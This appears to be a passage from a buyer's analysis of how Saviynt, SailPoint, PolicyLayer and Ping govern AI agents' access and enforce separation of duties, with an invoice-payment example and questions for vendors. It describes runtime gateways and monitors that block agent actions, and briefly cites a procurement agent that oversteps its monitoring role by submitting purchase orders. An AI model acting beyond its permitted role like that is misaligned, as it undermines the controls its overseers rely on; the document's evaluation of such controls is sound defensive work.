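| June 15 | Press release | Judges and blocks actions in real time |

All three descriptions concern the same component, so separate products being ready at different times can't explain the difference. The gateway may already have controlled which tools an agent could reach, while its evaluation of individual actions was less mature. Sinha and Goyal describe a gateway that shows agents only the tools a company has published through it. But the press release presents the evaluation of individual actions as part of that day's release, so the conflict remains. Saviynt's free trial is probably the quickest way to resolve it.

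Even if the gateway checks every action, it checks whether the action fits the agent's purpose and the user's request, which is a different test from separation of duties. When Ana asks an agent on Thursday to pay invoice 4711, the agent's attempt to pay it fits her request, but the payment breaks rule 2 because of what she did on Monday.

The registration check has a similar gap. It compares an agent's declared goals with its tools and permissions, and a company can block the agent before deployment if it has too many. Sinha and Goyal describe a procurement agent that should only monitor inventory but starts submitting purchase orders and routing invoices for payment. The check should catch that agent's excess permissions. But it would not flag an agent registered "to enter and pay supplier invoices", because that agent needs both permissions for its stated purpose, even though it breaks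 rule 1.

Two other features could help with rule 4. According to Saviynt, the gateway detects whether an agent is acting on its own, for a person or through another agent. That is part of what a checker needs to link Ana to both of her agents.

Saviynt also lets people request access to an agent through the same approval process as for other resources. It is unclear from Saviynt's announcements whether conflict checks run on those requests. If they do, a company could make access to the invoice agent incompatible with access to the payment agent, so Ana could use only one of them. Like other static rules, this would also stop her from paying Ben's invoices through the payment agent if she had access to the invoice agent.

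The two posts and the press release don't mention separation of duties, so they provide no basis for a grade. They don't establish whether Saviynt applies its separation rules to agents' actions, or even to their entitlements. Saviynt's administrator documentation may answer this, and a buyer should ask for the relevant page.

### What SailPoint's agent product governs

SailPoint sells Human Fabric, formerly Identity Security Cloud, to govern people's access, and Agentic Fabric to govern agents and other non-human identities. Agentic Fabric became generally available on August 4, 2026, according to SailPoint's *The definitive identity security solution built to protect, govern, and empower* (2026).

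SailPoint's *New Product* (2026) describes a registry that covers agents from 32 frameworks and platforms. Companies can assign human owners to each agent, replace owners who leave, review the agent's access and deactivate it. According to SailPoint's documentation, the product also tracks MCP servers, credentials and employees' devices.

A graph shows who can invoke an agent and what that agent can reach. This is most of the data needed to combine Ana's access with that of her agents, including any she uses but doesn't own. SailPoint's feature list doesn't include a conflict check on that combined access.

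It is harder to tell how much the product controls while an agent is working. *SailPoint introduces Agentic Fabric to govern, manage and secure AI agents* (Gliddon, 2026) reported in May that the product enforced real-time controls, but in August SailPoint marked its authorization feature for AI tools "Preview Only". That feature can, for example, stop the coding tool Cursor from connecting to an unapproved MCP server.

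SailPoint has since announced runtime authorization. FinWave Japan's trade report *SailPoint、自律型アイデンティティセキュリティとIdentityIQ 9.0を発表* (2026) lists it among the features that SailPoint presented on October 6 and began releasing in stages.

SailPoint also describes "Deny" policies for actions on MCP servers. In its example, a company blocks Claude from reading, writing or deleting messages in Slack, and the platform drops the connection before the action runs. A similar policy could stop an invoice agent from using the payment tool, as an allowlist does.

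SailPoint collects information that a history-based rule could use. Its Activity Center shows prompts and tool calls, with data from a browser extension, plugins, connectors and an MCP gateway, so it could cover more channels than a gateway's log alone. SailPoint says the Activity Center lets administrators see what happened, but doesn't describe using the records to decide whether Ana may pay an invoice.

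### SailPoint's separation-of-duties overhaul

In March 2026, SailPoint promised a "comprehensive Separation of Duties (SoD) revamp" for the second half of the year. Most of it had shipped by December.

The first part, better handling of violations, reached production between June 29 and July 9. Previously, SailPoint's cloud software treated every violation as open, even those a company had already dealt with. SailPoint's *New Capability* post gives the example of a branch employee who has to both write and cash checks during a colleague's two-week leave. The company can now record an accounting review as a temporary control. If the employee still has both permissions on day 15, the violation reopens. This suits the small offices GAO had in mind when it called for alternative controls.

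In the week of September 7, SailPoint added rules that can refer to whole roles as well as individual permissions. In a discussion with customers on its *New Capability* post about roles, the company explains that the software breaks each role down into its permissions before comparing them. A scan should therefore find the conflict in an "Accounts payable" role that contains both "create invoice" and "release payment", which Entra's package check misses.

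Breaking roles down may also produce false alarms. One customer asked about two conflicting roles, an auditor and an administrator, that both allow reading records. If a single shared permission is enough to trigger the rule, someone who can only read records would be in violation. SailPoint's answer in the discussion doesn't make clear whether this happens.

The most important change for rule 1 is a preventive engine that SailPoint announced in October. According to FinWave Japan, it blocks conflicting access when someone requests it and also detects conflicts with other requests awaiting approval.

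That second check addresses a gap that a customer documented in August. In the forum post *SoD Policy violation not shown to approver*, Sanjay described asking for permission to create purchase orders and permission to approve them in the same request. The approver saw no warning and granted both. The software detected the violation only when the policy next ran. Another forum member explained that the check considered only access the person already had, which is also how Okta's check works.

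It isn't clear whether the fix has reached every customer, because SailPoint is releasing its October features in stages. SailPoint's *Managing Policies* describes a "Block submission" setting that cancels conflicting requests, but it doesn't mention pending requests. A customer can check whether it has the fix by repeating Sanjay's test.

The overhaul doesn't extend these checks to agents. SailPoint's instructions define a violation as "a human identity" having access from both of a policy's lists. Its *Separation of Duties Overview* also describes the service as part of Human Fabric, and its *Navigate 2026 product announcements* (2026) places the new preventive checks under human governance. Microsoft's documentation is less clear because it doesn't specify whether "users" includes agents.

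Even for people, SailPoint's feature does less than the example in its instructions describes. In that example, people who record transactions shouldn't be able to issue payment "for those transactions", which, taken literally, is rule 2. But the software enforces rule 1, because it compares two lists of access.

SailPoint has announced one feature that might apply rule 1 to agents. Its new posture-management product is meant to find "toxic combinations" across human, machine and agent identities, and SailPoint elsewhere uses that term for separation-of-duties conflicts. FinWave Japan reports that the product is due in the fourth quarter of SailPoint's 2027 fiscal year. It would look for existing conflicts, then offer fixes or apply them automatically.

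For rule 1, SailPoint therefore gets "enforced by a documented feature" for people, if the customer chooses to block conflicting requests. For agents, it gets "announced without a documented mechanism" on the same rule. It gets "no support found" for rules 2, 3 and 4. SailPoint's Policy Center does enforce access and security policies on non-human identities, so a buyer should ask whether any of those policies can refer to earlier actions.

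SailPoint is also promoting just-in-time access, which gives people and agents permissions only when they need them. This limits the damage from a stolen credential, but it leaves the same gap in static checks as Entra's short-lived packages do.

### What PolicyLayer's gateway checks and records

PolicyLayer's *Put policy on every MCP tool call* describes policies that can allow a call, deny it, limit its rate or require approval. Rules can test a call's arguments, so a company could require approval for payments above $10,000, which is part of rule 3.

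PolicyLayer advertises that the "same call gets the same decision every time". This can't be literally true when a quota applies, because a call that passes in the morning may fail after the agent has used up its quota. Apart from quotas, this consistency has the same drawback for rule 2 as it has in Cedar.

The gateway's log records who made each call and which rule applied, but PolicyLayer also promises to redact argument values and never store them. This protects sensitive data, but invoice numbers are argument values too, so the log might show that Ana created an invoice on Monday and paid one on Thursday without showing whether it was the same invoice. PolicyLayer's page comparing gateways lists arguments among the things a log should contain, so a buyer should ask exactly what the gateway keeps.

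That page compares products on what a tool call may do, who is acting, when a human steps in and what gets recorded. The criteria are sensible, but a product could do well on all of them and still let Ana pay her own invoice.

### When public documentation is missing

A missing public page doesn't prove that a feature is missing. SailPoint, for example, told customers to request access to its August preview through their customer success manager.

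Running an open forum can also make a vendor look worse. Sanjay's test is public because SailPoint has such a forum, but customers who found the same fault in another vendor's product might report it only in private support tickets.

Some vendors document their products' limits plainly. Ping Identity's *PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud* explains that its governance software monitors agents' activity "after the fact", while Agent IAM Core and Agent Gateway enforce rules at run time. A customer who buys only the governance add-on can therefore tell that it won't block a payment.

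### Questions for a vendor

A buyer should first ask which component separates duties, whether it is generally available, and whether it checks permissions or individual actions. If the vendor claims to enforce more than rule 1, the buyer can then ask about the history behind each decision.

| Question | Requirement it tests | Answer that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions does the history contain? | A history shared across principals | Only the caller's, so Carla's and Dev's approvals are missing from Ben's history |
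| How long does it last? | Retention until the process ends | One day, although Ana created the invoice on Monday and pays on Thursday |
| Which agents does it cover, and does it identify the person behind each one? | The identity of the person | Each agent has its own history |
| Who supplies the session ID, and what happens when it changes? | A history shared across sessions | The caller chooses it, and a new ID starts an empty history |
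| Does each record include the invoice number? | An identifier for the item | The log contains only the tool's name |
| What if someone enters or pays an invoice in a browser? | Sight of every channel | The product sees only agents' calls |

The buyer should also ask who supplies the name of the invoice's creator and what happens if the name is missing. The agent's model shouldn't supply it, and a missing name should block the payment.

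A vendor that claims to enforce rules 2 and 4 should be able to demonstrate it before the sale. The buyer can create a test invoice through one agent and, a few days later, try to pay it through a second agent under the same person's login.
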